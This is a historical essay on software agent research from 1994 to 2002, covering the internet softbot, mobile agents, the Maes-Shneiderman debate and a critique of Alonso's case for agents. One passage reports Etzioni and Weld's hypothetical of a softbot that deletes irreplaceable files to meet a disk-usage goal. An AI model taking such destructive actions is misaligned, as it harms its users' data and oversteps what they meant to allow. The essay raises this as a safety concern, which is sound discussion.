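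Bounded optimality can serve as a definition of general competence if *E* is broad enough. Let *E* contain ordinary office buildings and all the errands their occupants might think of, and let *U* measure how many errands go well in a year. The best program for that *E* is the one Nilsson asked for, or as near to it as the machine allows. But if *E* contains only games of chess, the best program is a chess program, which also meets the definition of bounded optimality. Calling a system an agent, or even an optimal agent, therefore implies nothing about how many kinds of task it can do.

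The formula also doesn't help anyone find the program. A megabyte of memory has about eight million bits, so it can hold about 2^8,000,000 different programs, and "argmax" means only the one that scores highest, without giving a method for finding even a good one. In STRIPS planners, subsumption robots, BDI systems and hybrids, people did most of that work by writing the action lists, wiring the layers and filling the plan libraries, so the breadth of *E* depended largely on how much of this they were willing to do. A learning agent might do more of the work itself, and Russell thought that in some environments it would have to revise almost its entire mental structure to perform well. But researchers had mostly applied learning to single components, and Ferguson's TouringMachines did not learn at all.

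## Why the internet was said to need agents (1994 to 2002)

In 1993, Etzioni proposed that AI researchers work in software environments, largely because experiments there cost less than experiments with robots. As the internet spread, he and others began to argue that the internet itself needed agents, because people could not keep up with so much changing information without software acting for them. Alonso later gave this as one of his two reasons for building agents.

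An early version of the argument appeared in a request for research money, *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (1994), by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The report came out of a meeting AAAI held that April to help ARPA, the Pentagon agency that had paid for the internet's forerunner, decide which basic AI research to support. The US government was then planning a "national information infrastructure" to link homes, schools, hospitals and businesses. AAAI argued that this network would be too large, changeable and open for anyone to manage centrally, so the programs on it would have to be flexible in how they worked with people and with each other.

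One type of system AAAI proposed would specialise in finding information. A country doctor whose patient had a rare condition might ask it for treatments, or for an expert to consult. The system would have to interpret a vague request, choose which databases to search in the time available, recognise when several of them held the same information, and learn what this doctor usually wanted. AAAI expected useful but limited versions within five years and the full system in ten to twenty. The required abilities cover most of AI's subfields, as one would expect from an association seeking support for all of them. Still, the system would have needed those subfields to work together, unlike most projects of the time.

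### The internet softbot

Daniel Weld, a member of AAAI's committee, was already building something similar with Etzioni at the University of Washington. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) described an internet version of Etzioni's softbot. It used ordinary network commands where a robot would use arms and cameras. It acted through commands that sent mail or transferred files, and sensed through commands that looked up people and documents. The user stated a goal, and the softbot worked out which commands to use and in what order.

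Their main example is a request to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University), leaving out any drafts. The user fills in a form, and the softbot translates it into a goal in logic, roughly:

for every file *d*: Memo(*d*) ∧ Subject(*d*, budget) ∧ ¬Contains(*d*, "draft") → DeliveredTo(*d*, *m*)

In words, any file that is a memo about the budget and does not contain the word "draft" must reach *m*. The softbot first has to identify *m*. It may have a record of one Mitchell at CMU, but there could be others, since its records cover only a tiny part of the internet. It runs the standard command *finger*, which lists every Mitchell at CMU, and if there are several it prompts the user to choose. It also records that its list of Mitchells at CMU is now complete, so it won't have to search again. If the user had left out CMU, the same search would have covered the entire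 internet. The softbot estimates how much work a search will take before starting, and if the estimate is high it prompts the user for more detail.

Next the softbot plans the delivery. To send e-mail it needs an address, which it can get from a directory service called netfind. The softbot's description of netfind resembles a STRIPS action. The preconditions are the person's first name, last name, and city or institution, and the effect is that the softbot has the person's user name and machine. If the softbot lacks the person's institution, finding it becomes a subgoal. It might search bibliographic databases for a technical report by the person, read the institution from the report, and pass it to netfind. If one service is down, the softbot backtracks and tries another.

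A programmer could have written a script for any one of these requests, but would have had to fix the steps in advance and so anticipate every way the network might change. The softbot worked out its steps while running, from descriptions of what each command required and did.

The softbot also relaxed an assumption behind STRIPS, that the planner starts with all the facts it needs. Etzioni and Weld (1995), in *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, give the example of fetching all of one researcher's technical reports that the user does not already have. The softbot must find the computer that holds the reports, connect to it to see which are available, and check which of them the user has before it can plan the transfers.

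The softbot came close to what Nilsson would ask for in 1995, a general reasoner that chooses among specialised tools. But Nilsson wanted a program that could learn what a new tool was good for, whereas a person had to describe each new internet service to the softbot and write rules to guide the planner's search. In 1994 Etzioni and Weld reported that efficiency had not been a problem in practice. A year later they wrote that the planner needed extensive hand-coded rules to handle the requests they listed, and that the softbot rarely ran for more than a few days without needing a reboot.

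Etzioni and Weld also worried about safety. A softbot told to bring disk use below 90 per cent might delete irreplaceable files. Deleting them would achieve the goal, so even a planner guaranteed to achieve its goals could do it. Etzioni and Weld wanted a softbot to refuse destructive changes, tidy up after itself, use few resources, and block human actions with unintended consequences, but they had not yet built any of this. The problem gets worse as the agent becomes more capable, because a better planner finds more ways to reach a goal, including ways its user never thought to forbid.

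### Remote programming and mobile agents

The softbot stayed on one computer and sent commands to others. Another idea was to send the program itself to the other computers. General Magic, a Californian company, developed a language called Telescript for this purpose. Telescript's designer, James White, called the approach remote programming and contrasted it with remote procedure calls, in which one computer sends another a request to run a procedure and waits for the answer.

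Suppose someone wants to delete every file more than two months old from a distant server. With remote procedure calls, the user's computer requests a list of files and their ages, then sends a separate request to delete each old file. Each request gets a reply, so deleting *n* files takes 2(*n* + 1) messages, or 1,002 messages for 500 files, and the user's computer has to stay connected throughout. With remote programming, the user's computer sends a small program that finds and deletes the old files on the server, then reports back. That takes two messages however many files there are. The user can disconnect while the program runs, which was an advantage when connections were slow and people paid for them by the minute.

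A mobile agent is a program that can move from computer to computer as it runs. A Telescript agent could stop in the middle of its work, travel to another computer with its data, and continue from the same point. It might visit several online shops in turn, compare their prices and buy from the cheapest.

For this to work, every computer that an agent visits must run an interpreter for its language, and in 1995 Etzioni and Weld noted that few did. The computer's owner also has to trust a stranger's program, and the program's owner has to trust a computer that can inspect it. Etzioni and Weld saw no reason for their softbot to travel, since its commands already reached other machines and travelling might expose its user's private goals. The saving in messages also disappears if the server offers a single command to delete everything older than two months, because an ordinary call then needs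 only two messages as well. Remote programming has a clear advantage only for requests that the server's owner did not foresee.

In 1995 Colin Harrison, David Chess and Aaron Kershenbaum of IBM examined the claimed advantages of mobile agents and found that other methods could provide almost all of them individually. They still found the combination attractive, because one general mechanism could replace many special ones. But the case for mobility concerns where a program should run. A program that moves between machines can follow a fixed script, and most Telescript agents did little more than that.

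### Maes and Shneiderman on delegation

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued for agents from the user's point of view. In *Intelligent Software*, a 1995 article for *Scientific American*, she observed that computers did nothing until somebody typed, clicked or touched the screen, which interface designers call direct manipulation. Maes thought that if untrained people were to use the new networks, direct manipulation would have to give way to delegation, with software acting for users according to their interests. She said that better interfaces would not be enough in an interview with *Wired* that year, which Elon University includes in a collection of early predictions about the internet.

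Maes thought the products then on sale "barely justify the name" of agent. Her example was an executive who wants an assistant to see every message about a meeting. With those products, the executive had to write a rule that forwards any message containing the word "meeting". AI researchers would have given the program general knowledge, such as that executives have assistants and that assistants need to know about meetings, and let it deduce that it should forward the message. Maes preferred a third method, in which the agent watches the executive forward such messages and then offers to do it automatically. For an unfamiliar kind of message, it can query other people's agents about what their owners do with such messages.

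Maes's method needs no theory of how offices work, and she pointed out that forty years of work on knowledge-based agents had not produced one that anybody could buy. But her agent can only take over tasks that its owner, or another agent's owner, already does repeatedly. This is useful, but a long way from handling a task that nobody has shown it.

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982, thought the move toward agents was a mistake. He and Maes debated the question at two conferences in 1997 (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*). Maes argued that the computer environment had changed. Twenty years earlier, a computer typically had one user, and files stayed where that user put them. The web had many authors and no overall structure, and its pages could move or disappear at any time. Its users also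 had less training than earlier computer users and more to keep track of, so she argued that they had to delegate.

Shneiderman, who spoke first, had built his case on demonstrations of what people can do when they see all the data at once. One display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on their treatment. Unexpected lines appeared, and his team suspected a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found that each line represented a police raid, with young people from the same county who had arrived on the same day on the same drugs charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns that the eye picks out in a tenth of a second.

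His deeper objection concerned responsibility. If people can see what a program is doing and predict what it will do next, they can answer for the result. He thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encouraged people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators had caused. At one of the debates, he recalled, Maes had suggested that his autofocus camera, which a colleague was using to photograph the event, was a sort of agent. Most of the pictures came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. The colleague had not known that it focuses on whatever is in the centre of the frame.

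Maes accepted the value of good displays and said that agents would need them too. But Shneiderman's users were mostly professionals working with orderly data, whereas hers might spend a few hours a week on the web. She also disagreed that delegation means losing all control. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still want a mechanic to do it, and would not mind leaving the details to him as long as the car worked. She agreed that people should be responsible for their agents, but did not see why this was more of a problem for agents than for other software.

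By the end, Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the title suggests. Shneiderman accepted that a program could adapt out of sight, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature, as long as the interface stayed predictable. Maes agreed that users must be able to understand and bypass an agent, and that the most successful agents so far had been nearly invisible. Shneiderman had looked for agents on the website of Firefly, a recommendation service run by a company Maes had co-founded, and found only a pleasant interface of the kind he advocated.

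Maes made the stronger case about whether people would want to delegate. But when an audience member asked about hospitals and cockpits, she said that she worked on tasks where errors did little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that always did the right thing. A bad film recommendation wastes a moment, while a softbot that erases a disk can destroy a year's work. Shneiderman's demand for predictability was much harder to answer for the jobs most worth delegating, which often involve money, private documents or other people.

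### What an open network was supposed to require

Software engineers reached a similar conclusion by another route. Jennings (2000), in *On agent-based software engineering*, described an open network as one with no single organisation in charge, software that represents many different interests, and constant change. Nobody designs such a system as a whole. It consists of whatever independently written programs happen to be interacting at the moment. Jennings listed what those programs would have to do and concluded that they would have to be agents. Zambonelli, Jennings and colleagues, in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering for Internet Applications*, added that many of the programs would be self-interested. Each property of the network corresponds to a property of agents:

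| Property of the network | Difficulty for an ordinary program | Agent property |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed: information and control are in many places | A central controller works from an out-of-date picture | Autonomy: each program decides from its own situation |
| Changing: services appear, move and fail | A fixed sequence of steps stops working | Reactivity and proactiveness: the program notices changes and tries alternatives |
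| Open: unknown programs join at any time | The designer cannot plan every interaction in advance | Social ability: the program can start and answer unforeseen exchanges |
| Many owners: programs serve different interests | Other programs may not cooperate | Ability to refuse and negotiate, and to take account of who owes what to whom |

Jennings's main example was a factory that makes cars to individual order. The standard method was to schedule the whole factory each day, but machines break down and jobs overrun, so the schedule was rarely right for long. Several companies had instead given each part and each machine its own agent. A part's agent tries to get the part to the end of the line with all its operations done, and a machine's agent tries to keep the machine busy.

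The agents can assign tasks using the Contract Net, a procedure Reid Smith published in 1980. An agent with a task announces it, other agents bid, and the first agent awards the task to the best bidder. Suppose a door needs drilling, and one machine bids ten minutes and another fifteen. The door's agent accepts the first bid. If that machine then breaks down, the agent announces the task again and awards it to the second machine, without anyone having to redo the factory's schedule. Jennings reported that these systems increased throughput and coped better with failures.

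This is good evidence for the first two rows of the table but weak evidence for the others, because a factory has one owner, who knows every machine and can program all the agents to cooperate. Zambonelli and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in the design methods of the time. They had based their own method, Gaia, on the assumptions that the designer knew all the agents beforehand and that the agents shared a goal, so they judged it unsuitable for internet applications. They proposed adding rules for the whole society of agents and having the medium that carried the messages enforce them, as an auction house enforces its rules on self-interested bidders.

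Jennings acknowledged that no measurements showed agents to be better than other methods of building software, and that the other methods lacked such evidence too. He argued instead that agents would suit any large system with many interacting parts, including software that had nothing to do with AI.

### Objects and agents

Most programmers in the 1990s already divided their software into objects, and many wondered what agents added. An object is a unit of a program that holds data together with procedures, called methods, for using that data. Other parts of the program can call the methods that the programmer makes public.

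In a hotel's booking system, an object that represents room 12 might have a public method, *book*, which takes a date and a guest's name. When another part of the program calls *book* for Friday, the object runs the method and reserves the room. The caller decides whether the method runs, which is why Jennings described objects as totally obedient to one another.

An agent that represents the hotel uses the hotel's goals to decide how to answer a request for the room on Friday. If it has information that a conference will fill the town that night, it may refuse, offer Saturday instead, or ask for a higher price. Objects that obey every request are convenient inside one company's program, because they all serve the same purpose. Between companies, this obedience would let an outside program control the hotel's rooms.

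An object can also refuse a request. A programmer can add a line to *book* that checks the date and returns "no" if there is a conference. Jennings did not expect agents to replace objects, and thought programmers could build agents out of them. But a programmer who calls an object's method normally assumes that it will do its job, while an agent's designer has to plan for other agents that refuse, bargain or take the initiative.

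The objection is a stronger argument against the link between agents and intelligence. One added line of code is enough to let a program refuse, so a network with many owners may need programs that can refuse requests without needing intelligent ones.

### Wooldridge's five trends

Michael Wooldridge opened his 2002 textbook, *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems*, with a broader historical case. He listed five trends in computing:

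- **Ubiquity:** cheap processors had spread into devices and places where computers once made no economic sense.
- **Interconnection:** computers that once worked alone had joined networks.
- **Intelligence:** the tasks that people could automate had become steadily more complex.
- **Delegation:** people were handing more control to computers, even in safety-critical jobs such as flying aircraft.
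- **Human orientation:** programming had moved away from the machine's own terms, such as memory addresses, towards concepts closer to how people understand the world.

Wooldridge inferred from delegation and intelligence that people would need systems that can act for them without constant direction and represent their interests. Because of interconnection, he inferred, these systems would meet systems representing someone else, and so would have to cooperate, negotiate and sometimes compete. Human orientation made agents a natural next step for programmers, since people already explain each other's behaviour by goals and beliefs.

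The list has held up well as a description of computing, but it supports autonomy better than general competence. "Intelligence" in the list means that computers were doing harder tasks, and a separate specialised program might do each one. Delegation doesn't require general competence either, since an autopilot is given a great deal of control and can only fly.

### Protocols without intelligence

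The internet already worked without intelligent software, which made it the most awkward example for anyone who thought that an open network needed it. By 1994 it was distributed, constantly changing and open to newcomers, and it had thousands of owners. It ran on protocols, which are fixed rules for exchanging messages, and these required no planner, beliefs or desires. E-mail passed between computers whose owners had never heard of each other. When one route failed, the machines that forward data switched to another. The operators of each large network even decided which routes to accept from its neighbours, and engineers called such a network an "autonomous system".

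AAAI accepted part of this point in 1994. It conceded that machines can follow fixed protocols, but argued that any collaboration that includes people has to take account of how people work. It also argued that commercial systems such as Telescript coordinated programs only at a low level. These systems could not adapt to changes in their environment, and so could not automatically use new resources designed by others.

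The web shows where this reply is right. A browser could display a new site using the same protocol as for every other site. But it could not distinguish a site that sold flights from one that described a disease, so a person had to read the page and decide what to do with it. The protocol could stay simple because people supplied the understanding. Replacing the person with software means building that understanding into some part of the system. This seems to be the soundest form of the argument that the internet needed intelligent agents. It applies to the jobs people did on the network, and the network itself could run well without agents.

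Even some of those jobs needed less intelligence than their results suggested. Nwana's *Software Agents* (1996) described a system at Carnegie Mellon that arranged visits to the university. Its agents looked up a visitor's interests, found members of staff who shared them, and queried those people's calendar agents for free times. The system e-mailed anyone who had no calendar agent, then collected the answers, booked rooms and showed the schedule to a human organiser for approval. Nwana thought most people would call the system smart, but he attributed its smartness to cooperation between agents that could each do much less alone. The cooperation worked because the designers had settled beforehand which questions the agents would send one another and what the answers would mean.

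Jennings found the same tension in his own approach. When agents choose at run time whom to deal with and on what terms, nobody can reliably predict what the whole system will do. Designers avoided the problem by using protocols they could analyse mathematically, fixing the relationships between agents, or limiting the messages agents could exchange. Jennings acknowledged that each restriction took away some of the flexibility that was the reason for using agents.

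### The Semantic Web

In May 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, and his colleagues James Hendler and Ora Lassila proposed putting much of the missing understanding into the web's pages. Their *Scientific American* article, "The Semantic Web", begins with a brother and sister, Pete and Lucy, whose mother needs physical therapy. Lucy asks her agent to arrange it. The agent gets the prescription from the doctor's agent, then looks for providers covered by the mother's insurance, within 20 miles of her home, and rated highly by trusted services. It compares their available appointments with the times when Pete or Lucy could drive her.

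Within a few minutes the agent has a plan, but Pete dislikes it because the hospital is across town and he would have to drive back in rush hour. He tells his own agent to search again with stricter limits on place and time. Lucy's agent passes on the data it has already collected, and Pete's agent finds a closer clinic with earlier appointments, but warns him that he will have to move some less important engagements.

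An agent could not have done this on the web of 2001, because a clinic's page was text and pictures for people to read. "The Semantic Web" proposed that the clinic publish the same facts in a form programs could use, as three-part statements of a thing, a property and a value, such as (*this clinic*, *offers*, *physical therapy*). Another clinic might use a different word for the same service, or one database might have "zip code" where another has "postal code". To connect such terms, the pages would point to ontologies, which are explicit, shared definitions of the concepts programs use when exchanging information. An ontology can record that two terms mean the same thing. It can also contain rules for drawing conclusions, for example that an address in a city is also in the city's state.

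Huhns and Stephens, in *Multiagent Systems for Internet Applications*, described the Semantic Web as a friendly environment for software agents, and it would have made the agents' work much easier. Lucy's agent needs to follow definitions, compare times and exchange messages, but does not need to understand English or know what an injury is. Berners-Lee and his co-authors wrote that agents could use a clinic's page without artificial intelligence on the scale of the talking machines in films.

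The Semantic Web offered a middle course between fixed protocols and clever programs. A general program could deal with an unfamiliar clinic if the clinic had described itself in terms the program could look up. The agents in the scenario mostly never appeared, in large part because someone had to write all those descriptions. Etzioni's group had written them for the softbot one service at a time. The Semantic Web left the job to the owners of millions of websites, and an agent could arrange therapy or flights only where enough owners had done it.

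## Alonso's argument that AI should build agents (2002)

By 2002 researchers had made two largely separate cases for agents. Nilsson wanted AI to return to the goal of general competence, while Etzioni, Maes, Jennings and others wanted software that could cope with the internet. Alonso (2002), in *AI and Agents*, combined the two, arguing that building the systems needed for the new networks would also bring AI closer to the general systems it had set out to build.

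### The argument in steps

Alonso wrote the argument as a short essay. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

1. AI set out to build intelligent systems of general competence and has not done so. Work on specialised tools alone has not brought that goal closer.
2. New technologies such as the internet demand personal, continuously running, autonomous systems.
3. Those systems will have to work in settings that are unpredictable, changing and usually social.
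4. To perform well in such settings, a system must be autonomous, flexible, social and general.
5. A system with these properties is an agent.
6. Therefore AI should build agents, which will both meet the new demand and bring the field closer to its original goal.

Alonso took the first premise from Nilsson and Wooldridge, who considered AI's failure to build generally competent systems the most persistent and troubling criticism of the field. Alonso wrote that after fifty years of research there was a feeling that it was time to go back to GOFAI, by which he meant the founders' ambition. He added that the new GOFAI could not rely on traditional software.

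Most of the argument depends on the fourth premise. Alonso argued that autonomy saves designers the tedious work of writing code for every decision, and that it is essential where nobody can direct a system closely, as with the NASA spacecraft that Remote Agent controlled. Flexibility is necessary because designers cannot foresee every situation and specify the best behaviour for each. On the internet, designers may not know which other agents theirs will meet, what languages and protocols those agents use, or whether they are hostile. An agent dealing with unfamiliar agents also needs social ability to recognise its opponents and form groups when that is profitable.

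The last property, generality, connects the argument to AI's original goal. Alonso wanted an agent to have a repertoire of actions "general enough to preserve its autonomy in dynamic environments", because an agent with too few abilities soon needs a person to step in. For instance, a travel agent program that can only book trains has to hand the problem back to the traveller when the railway goes on strike, while one that can also book buses, hotel rooms and hire cars can carry on alone.

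He also set a harder standard, writing that an agent can hardly count as intelligent if it can't eventually perform well in an environment different from the one its designers had in mind. "Eventually" gives the agent time to learn, but the standard requires more than a large repertoire, because the designers have to choose the repertoire before they know what the new environment will be.

### Learning, metaphor and a common project

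For this reason Alonso called the ability to learn and adapt one of the most important features of intelligence, perhaps the most important. He accepted that a program in a restricted domain has nothing to learn, but said that such a domain doesn't need an agent either, and that ordinary object-oriented software would be more appropriate. This concession makes the argument more careful, but limits it to jobs in which uncertainty is a real problem. It leaves open how many jobs on the internet are like that.

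Alonso refers to a growing literature on learning in agents but doesn't explain how an agent should learn. As an alternative to learning, he points to new planning algorithms. One was Graphplan, published in 1997. Other researchers had extended it to handle uncertain outcomes, for example by attaching probabilities to them or by planning a separate branch for each. Alonso thought it was too early to say which planning algorithm would dominate.

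Alonso also argued that agents are a natural metaphor, a point close to Wooldridge's trend of human orientation. Designers can model a BDI agent on the way they think about themselves, and users can understand it in the same terms. Alonso's examples include Sony's robot dog AIBO and STEVE, an animated tutor in a virtual environment. The metaphor is convenient for people, but it gives no reason to expect that the agents will be more capable. In *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development*, Wooldridge and Jennings warned that because the idea of an agent is so intuitive, developers may believe they understand it when they don't. People had attached the label "BDI" to so many different systems, many of them not BDI systems, that it had lost much of its meaning.

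Alonso also thought that multi-agent systems could bring AI's separate techniques together. Football-playing robots in the RoboCup competitions, for example, have to see, plan, move and cooperate in real time, so vision researchers and planning researchers have to make their programs work in the same machine. Jennings (2000) also reported that researchers were using agents as a framework to unite the subdisciplines needed for an intelligent entity. This answers part of Nilsson's complaint, since researchers who only build parts will not find out whether they fit together. But combining techniques does not by itself widen the range of tasks, since a robot built to play football can still only play football, even if it combines vision, planning and teamwork.

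### The arithmetic of dividing a problem

Finally, Alonso argued that when a problem is too large or unpredictable for a single program, designers can split it among several agents, each a specialist in one part. He cited research showing that this division reduces planning time, and the saving can be very large.

Suppose a planner has three possible actions at each step and needs a twelve-step plan. If it searches through whole sequences, it may have to examine 3¹² = 531,441 of them. If the problem separates into four independent parts of three steps each, each part has only 3³ = 27 possible sequences, so the planner examines at most 4 × 27 = 108, nearly five thousand times fewer. In general, with *b* choices per step, *n* steps and *m* equal, independent parts, the maximum number of sequences to examine falls from *bⁿ* to *m* × *b*ⁿᐟᵐ.

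The advantage grows with the size of the problem. A plan of 24 steps has about 282 billion possible sequences, but splitting it into eight independent parts of three steps each leaves only 216 in total.

The planner also has to find the parts. One method is to make a rough plan first and fill in the details later. If the rough plan has four large steps, with three choices for each, finding it takes up to 3⁴ = 81 more trials, which brings the total to at most 189, still a very small number.

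In *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (1991), Craig Knoblock showed that with enough levels of detail, this method can make a search grow linearly with the length of the solution instead of exponentially. In *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* (1993), Montgomery and Durfee gave the parts to different agents to solve at the same time. They calculated that the waiting time would grow only with the logarithm of the solution's length, and simulations of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle matched the calculation. The puzzle suits the method perfectly, because a planner can ignore the smallest disk, then the next smallest, and so on until only the largest is left. The planner solves this one-disk puzzle first, then adds the other disks back one at a time.

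Alonso used these results to support multi-agent systems. They are a very good argument for planning in levels but a much weaker one for using many agents, because most of the saving comes from dividing the problem, which one agent can do alone. In the twelve-step example, a single program that solves all four parts itself has to try only 108 sequences instead of 531,441. Four agents would cut the wait for the parts from 108 trials to 27, but the total work would still be 108 trials, plus the work of exchanging messages. In the Tower of Hanoi simulations, the agents together used more processor time than a single agent with the same hierarchy. Montgomery and Durfee also calculated that eight agents combining sightings of a vehicle into a track could work at most 3.75 times as fast as one agent, because they would be idle for much of the time.

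It also depends on several conditions. Montgomery and Durfee assume that the parts are equal in size, that the planner never has to revisit one part because of what happens in another, and that handing out the parts and collecting the results takes little work. If one part of the twelve-step plan takes nine steps and the other three take one each, the planner has to examine up to 3⁹ + (3 × 3) = 19,692 sequences, about 180 times as many as with equal parts.

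Interaction between the parts is a bigger problem. If some solutions to the first part make the fourth impossible, the planner has to go back and try other combinations, and in the worst case it tries all 27⁴ = 531,441 of them. That is as many as in the original search, and the planner has also done the work of dividing the problem. The stack of three blocks that caused trouble for early planners is a small example of parts that interact.

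Montgomery and Durfee tested a more realistic case with simulated robots that delivered packages without colliding. In one version, every robot negotiated with every other. In another, the robots formed four teams, each working in its own quarter of the area, and the team leaders coordinated between teams. The robots finished sooner in teams when no package had to leave its quarter.

When packages could go anywhere, a team often had to leave a package at its boundary for the next team, which had to negotiate again to deliver it. With few robots, the teams were now slower than robots negotiating individually. The teams became faster again only as the number of robots rose, because the work of individual negotiation grew roughly with the cube of that number. Every pair of robots had to negotiate, and each change of plan required further checks with the others.

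The researchers drew the boundaries of the four quarters themselves, but a general agent would have to find such divisions on its own. According to *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, one of Knoblock's automatic methods for finding them made planning exponentially faster in some cases, but Bäckström and Jonsson showed in 1995 that it could also produce solutions exponentially longer than necessary. Few methods, if any, guarantee that the division will help.

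### A requirement is not a method

Alonso's fourth premise specifies what an agent must be able to do, but not how to build one. Wooldridge and Jennings had already warned developers that adopting agents would not necessarily make a task tractable if it was too hard to automate by other means, because somebody would still have to write the components that do the work, using existing techniques.

The word "general" also changes its meaning during the argument. In the fourth premise, it means that an agent has enough different actions to stay autonomous in its own environment, but in the original goal of AI it meant competence across many kinds of task. The travel program might stay autonomous with a few dozen travel actions and be no closer to diagnosing an illness or repairing a car. So even if every premise is true, the second half of the conclusion follows only with the further claim that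 the generality an agent needs for its own job will carry over to other jobs.

A good reply to both points is that a requirement can direct research even if it supplies no method, because it determines which failures researchers have to deal with. A chess program never encounters anything outside chess, whereas Etzioni's softbot ran into missing information almost at once, and his group had to develop a planner that could look for facts it lacked.

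The two meanings of "general" are related, because the more completely a system takes over even one ordinary job from people, the more it needs the broad understanding they use in all their jobs. MYCIN only had to choose drugs, but its advice on cholera was inadequate because it had no concept of a patient who might die. The travel program would eventually have to read a strike notice, argue about a refund and decide what to do about a passenger who falls ill.

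This reply seems right, but only if the software takes over the whole job. MYCIN's builders avoided the problem by leaving a physician in charge, and builders of internet software could also leave a person in charge. Alonso doesn't show that they would choose the harder task of automating the whole job.

### Narrow programs and the market

Companies had good reasons to choose the easier course. A Unix daemon, a program that runs in the background, can deliver mail for months without human direction. It is continuous and in some sense autonomous, but it needs no general competence. Alonso noted that the field had no accepted definition of an agent and that people could regard any such program as one. If such programs count as agents, much of the demand in his second premise was for software that already existed.

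Wooldridge and Jennings observed that a custom-built program is easier to develop than a general architecture and more likely to meet the needs of a single application. General solutions cost more and often need extensive changes for each new use. They thought that claims of a seemingly endless range of applications for agent architectures resembled the early claims for general problem solvers. Vidal, in *Pitfalls of Agent Development*, similarly advised developers not to believe that their agents have to be smart, because people are already smart and agents can sometimes exploit this.

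Alonso's own remarks about robots also support the objection. He reported that after 25 years of intensive research, more than 90 per cent of industrial robots were still doing spot welding and spray painting. He presented this as bad news that new work on vision and navigation might soon change. But an employer who can arrange the setting to suit a machine often doesn't need a flexible one. Factories bought a great deal of automation during those years, mostly machines that repeated one movement in a setting arranged for them.

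In Alonso's defence, he had already excluded such cases by conceding that restricted domains need no agents. Narrow programs also leave people to do the work that Nilsson wanted a habile system to take over. That work costs money, so there probably was demand for general competence in 2002, even if few customers expected to find it for sale. This demand shows that success would be valuable, but not that agent research was getting closer to it, and companies that could not wait would keep paying for narrow programs.

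### Specialists and general competence

The advice to divide large problems among specialists is hard to reconcile with the goal of general competence. Nilsson had complained that the field was building tools, and a specialist agent that does one part of a problem is such a tool. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, openly defended specialisation in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a program that could create physical theories as well as Einstein but was very poor at ordinary language. It would count as only partly intelligent in the Turing test, where a judge decides from a conversation whether the other party is human. He thought AI researchers should nonetheless study the dimensions of intelligence more or less separately and be satisfied for a long time with "partial intelligence".

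Alonso recommended dividing the task among specialists, whereas Feigenbaum recommended dividing the research. A system made of specialists can be more general than any one of them, as Nilsson's habile system would have been. Alonso later gave the example of an operating theatre, where surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses together do what none of them could do alone.

The comparison also shows that teams of software agents lacked general abilities. The people in an operating theatre are generalists who have specialised. If the lights fail, the nurse can understand the problem, explain it to a stranger and help improvise a solution, though none of this is part of a nurse's training. A specialised software agent can usually do nothing outside its specialism.

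Some part of the system therefore has to recognise what an unfamiliar problem requires and which specialists could help. The Contract Net leaves this to bidding, where each agent decides whether it can do the announced task. Bidding works when the designers have described the types of task beforehand, but if a task fits none of the descriptions, no agent bids. The general competence would have to lie in dividing and assigning the work, and the arithmetic of division applies only after that has been done.

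Alonso's case for agents also combines two kinds of multi-agent system, which he separated in 2014. In distributed problem solving, one designer controls all the agents and gives them a common goal. In a multi-agent system in the strict sense, each agent has its own designer and pursues its own interests. Montgomery and Durfee's savings came from a system of the first kind, in which the robots accepted whatever arrangement helped the group, but the internet is a system of the second kind. A hotel's agent might refuse its part of the plan, or charge so much for it that the other agents have to start again, and the parts of the plan would then no longer be independent.

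### What Alonso thought was missing

Alonso did not see agents as a solution to every problem. He acknowledged that his defence of them might seem out of date, because companies such as Microsoft and IBM already had agent research groups, and developers had reported applications in areas from manufacturing to medical care. But theory and practice had developed largely separately. Most designers either borrowed a method meant for objects or relied on intuition, and Alonso listed what they would need before agents could become standard. The table's second column gives his 2002 list, and the third gives the position he described in his 2014 chapter for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*.

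| Gap | 2002 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Design description | No agreed definition of an agent and no standard language for describing designs | Designers still mostly used UML, a notation made for object-oriented software |
| Verification | A need for formal methods to check that an agent's behaviour matches its specification | Proper methods still lacking |
| Programming languages | Small, simple languages such as AGENT-0, useful mainly for testing ideas | Still mainly for testing ideas |
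| Communication and ontologies | Competing standards for messages, and ontologies often informal or hidden in an agent's code | Much the same |
| Reuse | A need for models and components that work in more than one system | The same need |
| Security and trust | A need for authentication, privacy, auditing, accountability, and defences against malicious or incompetent agents | The same list |

Some of these gaps were about customers as much as technology. In December 2001, participants at an Amsterdam meeting of AgentLink, a European network for agent research, heard that users disliked new systems that were expensive and hard to learn, and preferred to add to their old ones. Alonso also thought that people would not delegate to agents they could not trust, and that an agent should behave fairly predictably and be able to explain its actions. Shneiderman had used the demand for predictability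 to argue against agents, but Alonso treated it as a requirement that agents should meet.

Alonso asked for agents that are predictable and that learn, but did not explain how to reconcile these conflicting properties. Designers can check a fixed program against its specification before they release it. An agent that keeps learning will later behave in ways that nobody has written down, so the check would have to cover everything it might learn.

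Every item on the list would help people build, connect or trust agents, but none is a method for making an agent competent at unfamiliar tasks. If all six gaps had been closed, a company could have bought reliable, well-documented agents that exchanged messages in a standard language but still did only one job each. The list is a much better plan for meeting the demand for internet software than for achieving the original goal of AI.

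### The 2014 version

The handbook chapter kept most of the essay's structure and much of its wording, but dropped the term "GOFAI". Alonso now wrote of a "new" AI, and used "traditional AI" for both symbolic planners and reactive robots. He still argued that new technologies demanded autonomous, flexible systems, and thought that electronic commerce and social software, such as PayPal and Facebook, would develop fully only if their builders adopted an agent perspective. In his summary of the published chapter, he criticised the older approaches for concentrating on single, isolated systems that followed pre-set rules, and did not mention general competence.

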